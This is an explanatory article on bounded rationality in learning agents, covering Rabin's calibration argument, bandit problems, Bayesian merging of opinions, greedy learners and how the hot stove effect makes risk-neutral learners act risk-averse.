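# Bounded rationality in learning agents: how limited experience produces risk aversion and behavioural variation

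## What is bounded rationality in an agent that learns?

Bounded rationality is decision making under limits of information, time, memory or computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for his 1955 proposal to replace the perfectly informed and perfectly calculating agent of economic theory with one that has the limits of real organisms. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists now apply the term to a wide range of models.

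One such limit is experience. An agent that has tried each action only a few times may know exactly what it wants but not which action is most likely to achieve it. The standard theory of choice doesn't account for how such an agent can come to prefer safe options without disliking risk, or how two copies of it can settle into different habits.

### Expected utility and the price of risk

The standard theory describes a gamble as a list of possible payoffs x, each with a probability p, and gives every payoff a number u(x), its utility to the agent. The expected utility of the gamble is the sum of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

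V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An agent will always choose as though it were computing this sum and taking the option with the largest V if its preferences meet three conditions. It must rank all gambles consistently, it must not treat any gamble as infinitely better than another, and its ranking of two gambles must stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. An agent that also knows its options and their odds, and calculates the sum without error, is an exact maximiser.

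Risk aversion is the behaviour of choosing a sure or less variable payoff over a more variable one with an equal or higher mean. The textbook cause is a concave utility function, in which each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its wealth, and a coin flip will leave it with either $10,000 or $40,000. The square roots are 100 and 200, so the expected utility is 150. A sure $22,500 has the same utility, so this amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gamble's mean is $25,000, and the difference of $2,500 is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. An agent whose utility is linear in wealth is risk-neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its mean payoff and has a risk premium of zero.

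The risk premium shrinks quickly as the stakes fall. Suppose the square-root agent has $22,500 and can take a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. The mean gain is $5, the certainty equivalent is a gain of $4.88, and the risk premium is 12 cents. The agent takes the bet, and would refuse it only if its total wealth were less than about $551.

### Rabin's calibration argument

Many people who own far more than $551 would refuse that bet. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, the economist Matthew Rabin (2000) showed that their utility would have to be absurdly concave for concavity to be the reason.

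If an agent refuses a coin flip between losing $10 and gaining $11, whatever its wealth W, then the $11 it might gain is worth no more to it than the $10 it might lose. Since each dollar is worth less than the one before, a dollar at wealth W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at W − 10. The agent would refuse the same bet if it were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh over the next $21, and again over the $21 after that.

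The drops compound. Adding up every dollar above present wealth, without end, gives at most 21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231 times the value of one dollar now. In the other direction dollars become more precious by at least a tenth every $21, and a loss of $168 costs the agent at least 240 times the value of a dollar now. The agent must therefore turn down a coin flip between losing $168 and gaining any sum whatever. Rabin's own theorem draws the bounds tighter and brings the $168 down to $100. It assumes only that utility rises with wealth and is concave. Some of the pairs he lists:

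| Coin flip refused at every level of wealth | Coin flip the agent must then refuse |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,250 | lose $6,000 or gain any sum |

Rabin's conclusion also holds when a person refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth, rather than at every level. Suppose she refuses to risk $100 to win $105 only while her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and her utility is not convex above that. At $340,000 she must then refuse to risk $4,000 to win $635,670. Rabin also discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who would not stake $100 to win $200 on one coin flip. Expected utility theory implies that someone who refuses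 this bet over a wide enough range of wealth should also refuse a series of a hundred such flips. The series has a mean gain of $5,000 and about one chance in 2,300 of losing any money.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply by the economists Cox and Sadiraj that the absurdity arises with utility of wealth but not with utility of income. The reply is mathematically correct, but an agent with utility of income judges gains and losses relative to its current position, which is already a large departure from the textbook agent. Giving up the expected utility formula is not enough on its own to avoid the problem, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general theories without it.

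Rabin's preferred explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The evidence for it is good, though more mixed than it once seemed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an early estimate that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and a 2024 meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 1.97 and a median of 1.69. It also cites experiments by Yechiam and colleagues in which people's choices showed no loss aversion when the choices were repeated or the stakes were small.

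Readers of *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a forum post that retells Rabin's argument, suggested a different explanation. One wrote that they would turn down such a bet because whoever offers it most likely knows something about the coin, but would gladly take it if cheating were very hard. Another suggested that a person who doubts the stated odds may be reasoning soundly from past encounters with crooked card games and extended warranties. Such doubt comes from what a person has learned about strangers and bets, and it is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the curvature of their utility function.

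Rabin's result is consistent with concave utility explaining aversion to large risks, such as the loss of a house. But it gives us reason to look for another source of risk aversion at modest stakes, and learning is a candidate. Learning cannot be the whole explanation, because Rabin states the odds of his bets, and an agent that believes those odds has nothing left to learn about them.

### Simon's proposal

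Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from what an agent knows and can work out, whereas loss aversion changes what the agent cares about. The "economic man" of traditional theory has clear and voluminous knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and the skill to calculate which course of action serves them best. Simon wanted an account of rational behaviour that requires only the information and calculation that real organisms can manage. The summary of his 1953 draft of the same title mentioned only limited computational ability. In the published paper he added limited information, and argued that the state of information can be treated as a property of the decision maker just as well as of the environment.

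Simon's best-known idea is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The paper also briefly describes an agent that learns. Simon wrote that one way to discover an option's payoff is to choose it and experience the consequences, in which case the information gained is part of the payoff. He added that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some.

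His appendix uses the example of selling a house. A seller who knows the probability of every offer on every future day can compute the best price to hold out for. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price and raises or lowers it as offers come in, until one is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. Two such sellers with identical houses and identical wishes could easily sell at different prices because they had seen different buyers.

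### Too little experience, too little computation, and simple rules

"Bounded" covers several conditions that affect risk taking differently. The seller who has seen only a few offers lacks experience, so seeing more offers would help him much more than thinking longer.

An agent can also have all the relevant facts and be unable to use them. The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* give the example of an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the listener already knows, but hardly anyone would find it in time. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ variations, and found that a player looking for a clearly good move could get by with examining fewer than a hundred. Attention is also limited, so a shopper who wants soap and knows where it is can still leave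 the shop without it. When gathering facts or calculating takes time or other resources, an agent may also do well to stop before it has finished.

Simple rules are a response to these shortages. A fielder catches a ball by moving so that the angle between himself and the ball stays within a certain range, which brings him to where it lands without having to calculate its trajectory. This example comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The lecture notes sensibly conclude from it that a habit or rule of thumb may be an efficient way to maximise expected utility, since expected utility theory specifies which act to choose but not how to find it. Whether a rule also leads an agent to favour safe or risky options depends on the rule.

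People have limited memory, computing power and experience all at once, but a model can separate these limits. Limited experience is the one that constrains even an ideal reasoner. An agent with perfect memory and unlimited computing power would still not know a slot machine's average payout after three pulls.

### Risk and uncertainty

A bet on a fair coin involves risk in the narrow sense, because the agent knows the odds but not the outcome. Under uncertainty, the agent does not know the odds either and has to estimate them.

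The lecture notes illustrate the difference with an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green to win £1,000. Offered the same prize for "red or blue" or for "green or blue", many of the same people choose "green or blue". If they like money and nothing else is at stake, no estimate of the number of green balls is consistent with both choices, because the first implies fewer than 100 and the second more than 100. Both favoured bets have a known chance of winning, one in three for the first and two in three for the second.

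Ellsberg's chooser acts once and learns nothing about the urn. If she could draw a ball, look at it, put it back and draw again, she would gradually learn the unknown proportion, and her uncertainty would become risk. A learning agent is usually somewhere between uncertainty and risk. It need not dislike unknown odds, as people choosing from Ellsberg's urn tend to. It can treat its current estimates as the true odds and still behave quite differently from an agent that knows them.

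### The bandit problem

The usual model of such an agent is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs, and each time it sees only the payoff of the option it chose. For example, a doctor who gives each arriving patient one of two new drugs never sees how that patient would have done on the other. Until the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians mostly studied experiments whose size and composition were fixed in advance. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave an early formal treatment of experiments in which these depend on the results so far. The university lecture slides *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026) present the bandit as the simplest problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial,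 error and reward.

An agent in a bandit problem needs a way to learn from payoffs and a way to choose. For the learning, most models use one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + alpha × (payoff − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the error, the gap between the payoff the agent got and the one it expected. The learning rate, alpha, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the gap the agent closes. The course notes *Multi-armed bandit* derive the rule from the ordinary average. If alpha is 1/n at the nth payoff, the estimate equals the mean of all payoffs so far, and the agent can update it without storing them. With a constant alpha, recent payoffs weigh more than old ones. *Multi-Armed Bandits*, a reader's notes on the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, explains that this is useful because a plain average performs poorly when the true payoffs drift.

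Softmax is a common model of how the agent chooses. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(beta × the option's estimated value). Beta, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the agent's choices follow its estimates. When beta is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when beta is large, it nearly always picks the option that has the highest estimated value.

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One always pays 5, and the agent knows this. The other is a slot machine that pays 12 or 0 with equal chance, a mean of 6, but the agent does not know these odds. The agent is risk-neutral, so if it knew the odds it would choose the slot machine every time. Its initial estimate of the slot machine's mean payout is 6, which is correct. Alpha is 0.5, beta is 1, and the first three pulls pay 0, 12 and 0.

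| Pull | Old estimate | Payoff | Gap | Half the gap | New estimate | Chance of choosing the machine next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | −6 | −3 | 3 | 12% |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | +9 | +4.5 | 7.5 | 92% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −3.75 | 3.75 | 22% |

Before the first pull, the agent would have chosen the machine 73% of the time. After the third, it prefers the sure 5, and an observer would call it risk-averse. This preference depends heavily on the agent's settings. With an alpha of 0.1, the same three payoffs would have left its estimate at about 5.45, and it would still choose the machine 61% of the time. With an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 5, it would choose the machine about 0.2% of the time.

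The agent always valued a payoff of 12 at 12. It is cautious only because its estimate is too low, and it can correct that estimate only by pulling the lever it now mostly avoids. This trap is known as the hot stove effect.

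## Why do exact maximisers behave alike while identical learners diverge?

If the slot machine in the last example had paid 12, 0 and 12 instead of 0, 12 and 0, the agent's estimate would have ended at 8.25 rather than 3.75, and it would choose the machine 96% of the time rather than 22%. Two copies of the same agent can therefore behave quite differently after only three pulls. Two risk-neutral exact maximisers facing the same machine would both choose it every time.

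### The same inputs give the same best actions

An exact maximiser's choice depends only on its utility function, its options and their odds. Two maximisers that share all three compute the same V for every option, so they find the same set of best actions. If only one action is best, both choose it. Past luck does not affect the calculation because a maximiser already knows the odds. Losing ten times on the machine gives it no new information about them.

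The lecture notes *Bounded Rationality* give an extreme case of exact maximisers behaving alike. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White has a strategy that always wins, or Black has one, or both can force a draw. Ideal agents who cared only about winning would know which of these is true, so every pair of them would end the game in the same way before the first move, either with the same side resigning or with an agreed draw.

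Exact maximisers are sure to behave alike only if they have the same utility function, options and beliefs, and only one action is best. The simplest exception is a tie. A risk-neutral agent choosing between a sure 0 and an even bet on +1 or −1 has two best actions and may take either. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026), a review of how reinforcement learning could model variation among animals, discusses a case that resembles a tie. An animal may have many strategies that trade speed against accuracy, none of which is both faster and more accurate than another. But once an agent has fixed how much accuracy it will give up for speed, usually only one of these strategies is best. Maximisers that choose different strategies would therefore mostly have different utility functions.

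Agents with the same utility function may also start from different positions. The agent with square-root utility refuses the coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 only when it is poor. Agents can also have different options, especially when they compete. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider firms that all rank job candidates with the same algorithm. The firms still hire different people, because the first firm to hire takes the top candidate.

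In some games a maximiser has to be unpredictable. If every player of rock-paper-scissors chose rock, anyone could beat them with paper. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, each plays a mixed strategy, picking moves at random with set probabilities, here one third each. Two players using this strategy will make different moves two thirds of the time.

For learning, the most important exception is a difference in beliefs. An agent that does not know the odds can still maximise expected utility using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Two such agents with the same utility function but different beliefs may well choose differently. Under certain conditions, evidence will bring them into agreement.

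### Merging of opinions

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any data, and revises it by the rules of probability as data come in. Blackwell and Dubins (1962), in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, proved that two Bayesians who watch the same endless stream of data will come to agree about the future with probability one, provided that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Their priors may otherwise differ greatly. As data accumulate, the largest gap between the two agents' probabilities for any future event, however complicated, shrinks to zero.

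The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin. A sceptic starts as though it had seen one head and eight tails, so it gives heads a probability of 11%. An optimist starts as though it had seen eight heads and one tail, so it gives heads 89%. After n shared flips, their forecasts of the next flip differ by exactly 7/(n + 9), however the coin lands. In the lecture's simulation, about 64% of 600 flips are heads, and the forecasts end at 63.5% and 64.7%. The agents are slower to agree about the whole sequence of future flips. The largest difference between the probabilities they give the same future event falls from 0.99 to 0.23, and it remains that large because they still disagree somewhat about the coin's long-run frequency of heads.

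The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to everything they have seen so far. This ratio changes whenever they gave an observation different probabilities. If the priors are compatible, the ratio settles at a finite number above zero, which it could not do if the agents kept making different forecasts. If one agent is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 50% of the time and the other is certain that it is 60%, neither will ever change its forecast.

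Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require compatible priors, and that "with probability one" means only that the agents are sure they will agree. They also show that a finite amount of shared evidence can increase disagreement between Bayesians. Suppose two people assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to rain tomorrow, then watch a fair coin toss unrelated to the weather. Before the toss, both assign probability 0.5 to the claim that either the coin lands heads and it rains, or it lands tails and it stays dry. If the coin lands heads, their probabilities for the claim become 0.1 and 0.9.

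### Learners that choose their own data

Even with compatible priors and unlimited time, agents must see the same data for the Blackwell–Dubins result to apply. In a bandit problem, two learners that choose differently collect different data. Identical learners have the same prior but different evidence, the reverse of the sceptic and the optimist. QuantEcon contrasts the Blackwell–Dubins result with the economist Robert Aumann's work on such agents. In Aumann's theorem the agents also come to agree, but they must know each other's opinions, and learners that don't communicate lack that knowledge.

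*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) gives another interpretation of the Blackwell–Dubins result, that the predictions of Bayesian learners eventually become accurate. This is much weaker than it sounds for a learner that has given up on an option, because the accuracy only covers what the learner will see. If it now always takes a sure payoff of 0, it correctly predicts 0 every time, but it may still be quite wrong about the option it abandoned.

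### The gambler who quits

In a simple example, each learner in a large population can choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The gamble's mean payoff is 0.2, so every risk-neutral exact maximiser gambles every time. The learners do not know the odds. Each starts with the gamble, keeps an average of its payoffs and drops the gamble for good once the average falls below 0, which happens the first time its losses outnumber its wins.

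Let h be the chance that a learner ever falls one loss behind. It loses the first trial with probability 0.4 and quits at once. With probability 0.6 it wins, and must then fall two steps before it quits. The odds never change, so each step down has the same chance h, and the chance of both is h². Therefore:

h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is correct. If the chance of quitting within n trials is at most 2/3, the chance within n + 1 trials is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)² = 2/3, so it never exceeds 2/3. So two thirds of the learners eventually quit and one third never do.

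The problem is a form of gambler's ruin, in which a gambler plays until the money runs out. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* describes the version with an infinitely rich opponent, where ruin is the only possible end to the game. The gambler starts with i units and bets one unit at a time, winning with probability p and losing with probability q. When p is greater than q, the standard formulas that Sigman (2009) derives imply that the probability of ruin is (q/p)ⁱ. The quitting learner behaves like a gambler with one unit, so its probability of ruin is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

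The share of learners that have quit depends on the odds and the number of trials:

| Trials so far | Chance of +1 is 0.5 | Chance of +1 is 0.6 | Chance of +1 is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 49.6% | 23.2% |
| 9 | 75.4% | 58.8% | 24.8% |
| 99 | 92.0% | 66.5% | 25.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 25% |

At even odds, every learner eventually quits, but quitting doesn't lower their average payoff because the gamble averages 0, the same as the sure option. With a winning chance of 0.6, each learner who quits does so when exactly one unit down, and then forgoes an average of 0.2 per trial. Most quitters have very little evidence, since 60% of them quit after a single trial.

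An observer who started watching late would see a cautious majority and a bold minority, and might conclude that they had different tastes. The average would also be misleading, since no individual learner gambles a third of the time, even though the population as a whole does. Govoni and colleagues criticise reinforcement-learning research for this kind of averaging. Researchers usually train a model several times, each with a new random seed, the number that fixes its chance events. They then report the best run or the average, which hides the differences between runs.

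A learner's behaviour depends on the order of its payoffs as well as their total. Suppose its first three gambles would bring two wins and one loss. The learner is still gambling after all three if the loss comes second or third, but if the loss comes first, it quits and never sees the two wins. This effect of the order and luck of early experience on later behaviour is called path dependence, and experimenters have looked for it in sparrows as well as in people.

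When learners compete, early luck can also sort them into roles. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) traces four initially identical agents that compete under four market conditions, such as rising and falling prices. Each agent begins with a weight of 0.25 on every condition. A few chance wins under one condition make an agent better at it, and so more likely to win there again. After 500 rounds, each agent has a weight of 0.75 to 0.82 on a different condition. These agents end up with a division of labour, whereas the gambler who quits loses money.

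### Greedy learners

A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the highest average payoff so far, can quit a gamble permanently without an explicit rule against going back. Once the gamble's average falls below 0, the learner chooses the sure 0 instead. The gamble's average then stays fixed because the learner no longer tries it, so the sure 0 has the higher average on every later trial.

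Greedy learners also diverge when both options are uncertain. Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and each pays 0 otherwise. Every learner tries both once. For 20% of learners, the better option pays 0 and the worse one pays 1. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) explain in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that these learners never try the better option again. Its average stays at 0, while the other option's average stays above 0 because it includes at least one success. For another 30% of learners, the reverse happens, and they settle permanently on the better option with equally little evidence. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) extends the result to any number of options. If at least one option pays on its first try, a greedy learner abandons every option that did not.

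A longer trial period helps less than one might expect. A learner can go wrong because the better option fails on every initial try, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of tries. Slivkins points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that the true risk can be much larger, because the learner also goes wrong when the better option does only a little worse than it should. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds showing that the risk stays substantial until there are enough initial tries to tell the options apart. According to the summary in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), similar failures occur when learners are mildly optimistic or pessimistic, and when they are Bayesian. Even a Bayesian learner that plans its exploration optimally can stop exploring before it finds the better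 option.

A greedy learner escapes the trap if experience with one option tells it enough about the others. Suppose it knows that the two success chances in the example add up to 1.1. After many tries of the worse option, it learns that this option succeeds about half the time. It can then infer that the other succeeds about 60% of the time, and switch. Slivkins and colleagues show that, for a broad class of problems, the learner has some chance of getting stuck for good unless it could tell from each inferior option's true mean payoff alone that a better option exists. That chance may be very small.

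Sharing data makes learners behave alike again, but not necessarily correctly. If ten of the quitting gamblers took turns and each saw every payoff so far, they would all have the same record, so if they quit, they would quit at the same moment. The chance that all ten quit is two in three if they share data, but only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, if each learns alone.

Hedden and Raghavan find the same pattern in a more general setting. In their simulations, 1,000 greedy individuals choose in turn between two options with unknown chances of success. Either everyone sees all earlier results, or the individuals belong to separate groups that share results only among themselves. With more groups, the combined results identify the better option more often. Hedden and Raghavan prove that separate groups have this advantage over a single pool whenever the sequence of choices is long enough. They doubt that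 the problem is severe in practice, because large online platforms experiment on purpose and a little randomness or variety in people's preferences can supply the missing exploration.

### Three sources of variation

Among the gamblers who quit, differences in behaviour come only from luck in sampling. Real learners also differ because they choose partly at random and learn in different ways. Any of these three causes can produce the same record of choices, but further experience changes their effects differently.

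The effect of sampling luck fades as long as the learner keeps trying every option and weights each payoff equally. After ten trials of the 0.6 gamble, learners' averages typically lie about 0.31 above or below the true mean of 0.2. After a thousand trials, they lie about 0.03 away. If a learner stops trying the gamble, its error stays as it was on the last trial. A learner with a constant learning rate is an intermediate case. Its estimate never settles, because the latest payoff always gets the same weight, but the influence of earlier payoffs fades. With an alpha of 0.5, a payoff has less than 0.1% of its original weight after ten further updates. Copies of this learner will differ at any given moment, but as long as they all keep sampling, no copy will stay more pessimistic than the others.

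Over a short period, randomness in choice is easy to mistake for a difference in character. If two softmax learners with a beta of 1 both correctly value the slot machine at 6 and the sure option at 5, each chooses the machine 73% of the time, so they have a 39% chance of choosing differently on any one occasion. Over a thousand occasions, they will choose the machine about equally often.

Random choice can add to sampling luck, since it affects which payoffs a learner sees, but it can also help a learner recover from bad luck. If every learner that quit in the 0.6 example returned to the gamble on a random 5% of trials and kept updating its average, each would eventually go back to gambling permanently. Recovery may take a long time. The learner with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 5 chose the slot machine about 0.2% of the time after its bad start, so it would need about 500 choices on average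 before it tried the machine again.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, found that slower or less precise adaptation makes learners more willing to take up risky and new activities, but also more likely to persist with poor ones.

Differences in learning parameters can last however much experience the learners gain. With the correct estimates of 6 and 5, a learner with a beta of 5 chooses the machine 99.3% of the time, while one with a beta of 1 still chooses it only 73% of the time. Differences in patience can also have a lasting effect. A gambler that quits only when it is five losses behind has a (2/3)⁵ chance of ever quitting, or about 13%, compared with 67% for one that quits when it is one behind. The influence of starting estimates, by contrast, fades if the learner averages its payoffs and keeps sampling, as it did for the sceptic and the optimist.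 But starting estimates can have a permanent effect if they determine whether the learner samples at all.

With artificial learners, an experimenter can separate the effects of luck from those of lasting traits such as patience by wiping the learners' memories and running them again. Luck will then favour different individuals, while the patient learners will still be patient. Nobody can rerun a person's career. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research by the organisation theorist Jerker Denrell, cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin of chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had earlier worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks ran their firms with less debt and invested less. Path dependence would produce this pattern, but the managers were not randomly assigned to their earlier firms. Some may have been more cautious to begin with, and others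 may have correctly learned how much a bankruptcy costs.

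## How does a risk-neutral learner come to avoid risk?

A learner that sees only the payoffs of the options it chooses corrects overestimates of a gamble much faster than underestimates, and this difference makes learners cautious on average. If they corrected both errors at the same speed, luck alone would not make them cautious, because a gamble with symmetric payoffs gives as many learners a good start as a bad one, and the overconfident would balance the underconfident.

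### The hot stove effect

A risk-neutral softmax learner with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 3 chooses between a sure payoff and a gamble with the same mean. If its estimate of the gamble is 1 too high, it chooses the gamble 95% of the time, so it will probably try it on the next trial, and that payoff will halve the error on average. If its estimate is 1 too low, the next payoff from the gamble will also halve the error on average, but the learner chooses the gamble less than 5% of the time and will wait about 21 trials for that payoff. Until then, it takes the sure option and learns nothing about the gamble.

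A risk-neutral learner can come to avoid risk through the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. A learner tries an option again if it overestimates it, and so discovers the mistake, but it avoids options it underestimates, so those mistakes persist. This biases the learner against the gamble more than the sure option, because only varying payoffs can be misleadingly bad.

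A learner can become risk-averse even if it never gives up the gamble altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that sampling an option less after a poor start is enough. An animal that prefers one plant may still come across another while searching, and a firm that favours graduates of one university may hire a few from a second. Both keep learning about the less favoured option, but more slowly.

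Denrell's example is a learner that draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen. If the first two average +1, the next ten bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the one extra payoff brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts carry more weight in the final average. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected final average is −0.705.

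Denrell proved that the average is biased downwards for any payoff distribution whenever a better first sample leads the learner to take a larger second one. The bias shrinks as the samples grow, and it reverses if the learner draws more after a poor start, as an inspector might when revisiting restaurants that did badly. The learner in this example handles its data correctly, but its average is biased because the early payoffs determine how many later ones there will be. An average of a fixed number of payoffs would be unbiased.

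### From simulations to a theory

In *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996), the organisation theorist James March simulated learners that chose repeatedly between a sure payoff and a gamble with the same mean. When the payoffs were gains, the learners came to prefer the sure one, and the fastest to adapt preferred it most strongly. They at first favoured the gamble when the payoffs were losses, but this preference faded.

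People often show a similar pattern, avoiding risk with gains and seeking it with losses, which is usually explained by a difference in how they feel about the two. March's learners had no such difference built in. A greedy learner with an alpha of 0.5 gives a simple version of his results. It starts with an estimate of zero for each option and chooses at random when the estimates are tied.

Suppose the sure option pays 5 and the gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. A learner that tries the sure option first raises its estimate of that option above zero and chooses it every time after that. A learner that tries the gamble first and wins keeps choosing the gamble, while one that gets 0 still has the estimates it started with. Only 37.5% of learners choose the gamble on the second trial, and one third eventually settle on it permanently.

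If the payoffs are losses instead, the sure option loses 5 and the gamble loses either 10 or nothing. A learner that tries the sure option first does worse than the 0 it expected and switches to the gamble. The gamble loses nothing half the time, so it stays attractive for longer. On the second trial, 62.5% of learners choose the gamble. The share then drops to 41% and 23% on the next two trials, because a single loss of 10 lowers the gamble's estimate to −5, while the sure option's estimate stays slightly above −5. Eventually every learner takes the sure loss. Learners seek risk early on because their starting estimates are too optimistic about both options, and they do so only until they have learned what both are like.

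*Learning to deal with risk* later found a similar contrast in simulations of several other published models of adaptive learning. The simulated choices were risk-averse on average, more strongly for gains than for losses.

Denrell and March named the effect in 2001 and applied it more widely. They argued that caution and resistance to change, which people tend to attribute to the traits of individuals, organisations or cultures, could both result from repeating whatever has succeeded. Competition can also have this effect. If firms copy whatever did well last year, a risky practice that had one bad year may disappear from the industry, even if it is profitable on average. New practices are at the same disadvantage if they look worse at first than they are.

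Denrell turned these simulations into a formal theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007). He showed that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same mean and a symmetric distribution. The learner can also come to seek risk if the gamble is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually pays a little more than its mean and occasionally far less.

### How often the learner gambles in the long run

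The long-run share of risky choices has an exact formula when the gamble's payoffs are normally distributed. The sure option pays s, and the gamble has mean m and variance v. The learner updates its estimate of the gamble with a constant learning rate alpha and chooses by softmax. It soon learns s because that payoff never changes.

First consider the estimate only at the moments when the learner has just tried the gamble. Each new estimate is (1 − alpha) times the old one plus alpha times the latest payoff. After many tries the variance of these estimates settles at some value V. The old estimate and the new payoff are independent, so their variances add:

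V = (1 − alpha)²V + alpha²v

Solving for V gives:

V = alpha × v / (2 − alpha)

The estimates are normally distributed around the true mean m, with variance V. If each try counts once, they are correct on average.

The next step is to work out how long each estimate lasts. A learner whose estimate is q chooses the gamble with probability 1/(1 + exp(−beta(q − s))). While it takes the sure option, the estimate doesn't change, so neither does this probability. The average number of trials up to and including the next try is therefore one over the probability:

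average wait at estimate q = 1 + exp(−beta(q − s))

The wait has to be averaged over all the estimates the learner might hold. When q is normal with mean m and variance V, the average of exp(−beta × q) is exp(−beta × m + beta²V/2), a standard result. The learner tries the gamble once per wait, so its long-run share of risky choices is one over the average wait:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta(m − s) + beta² × alpha × v / (2(2 − alpha))))

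The last term is the hot stove effect. Without it, the expression would give the share for a softmax chooser that knows the odds. The term is positive because underestimating the mean lengthens the wait by more than overestimating it by the same amount shortens it. When m equals s and beta is 3, the wait is 2 trials if the estimate is right, about 1.2 trials if it is 0.58 too high, and 6.7 trials if it is 0.58 too low.

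With equal means, a variance of 1 and a beta of 3, a learner with an alpha of 0.5 chooses the gamble 18% of the time, and one with an alpha of 0.1 chooses it 44% of the time. A softmax chooser that knew the odds would choose it half the time.

The formula contains only the difference between m and s, so adding the same amount to every payoff, or subtracting it, does not change its result. In the long run this learner is as cautious with losses as with gains, which fits March's simulations, where the early risk seeking faded.

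The average error in the learner's estimate of the gamble depends on which trials are counted. With an alpha of 0.5, a beta of 3, a variance of 1 and equal means, the estimate is correct on average over the trials on which the learner chooses the gamble, but 1 too low over the trials on which it takes the sure option. Over all trials, the estimate is about 0.82 too low on average, because low estimates last much longer than high ones.

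### The price of variance

Rearranging the formula gives a simple interpretation:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta(m − c × v − s))), where c = alpha × beta / (2(2 − alpha))

In the long run, the learner chooses like a softmax agent that knows the odds but subtracts c from the gamble's value for every unit of variance. With alpha = 0.5 and beta = 3, c is 0.5, so a gamble with variance 1 must pay 0.5 more on average than the sure option for the learner to choose it half the time.

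The formula agrees with a threshold that Denrell derived in 2007. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) states the threshold for a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner is indifferent in the long run when beta = (2 − alpha)/alpha, or equivalently alpha(beta + 1) = 2. Above this threshold, it prefers the sure option, even though the gamble pays 50% more on average. The formula gives the same threshold when the charge equals the gamble's advantage. With m − s = 0.5 and v = 1, alpha × beta/(2(2 − alpha)) = 0.5, so alpha × beta = 2 − alpha.

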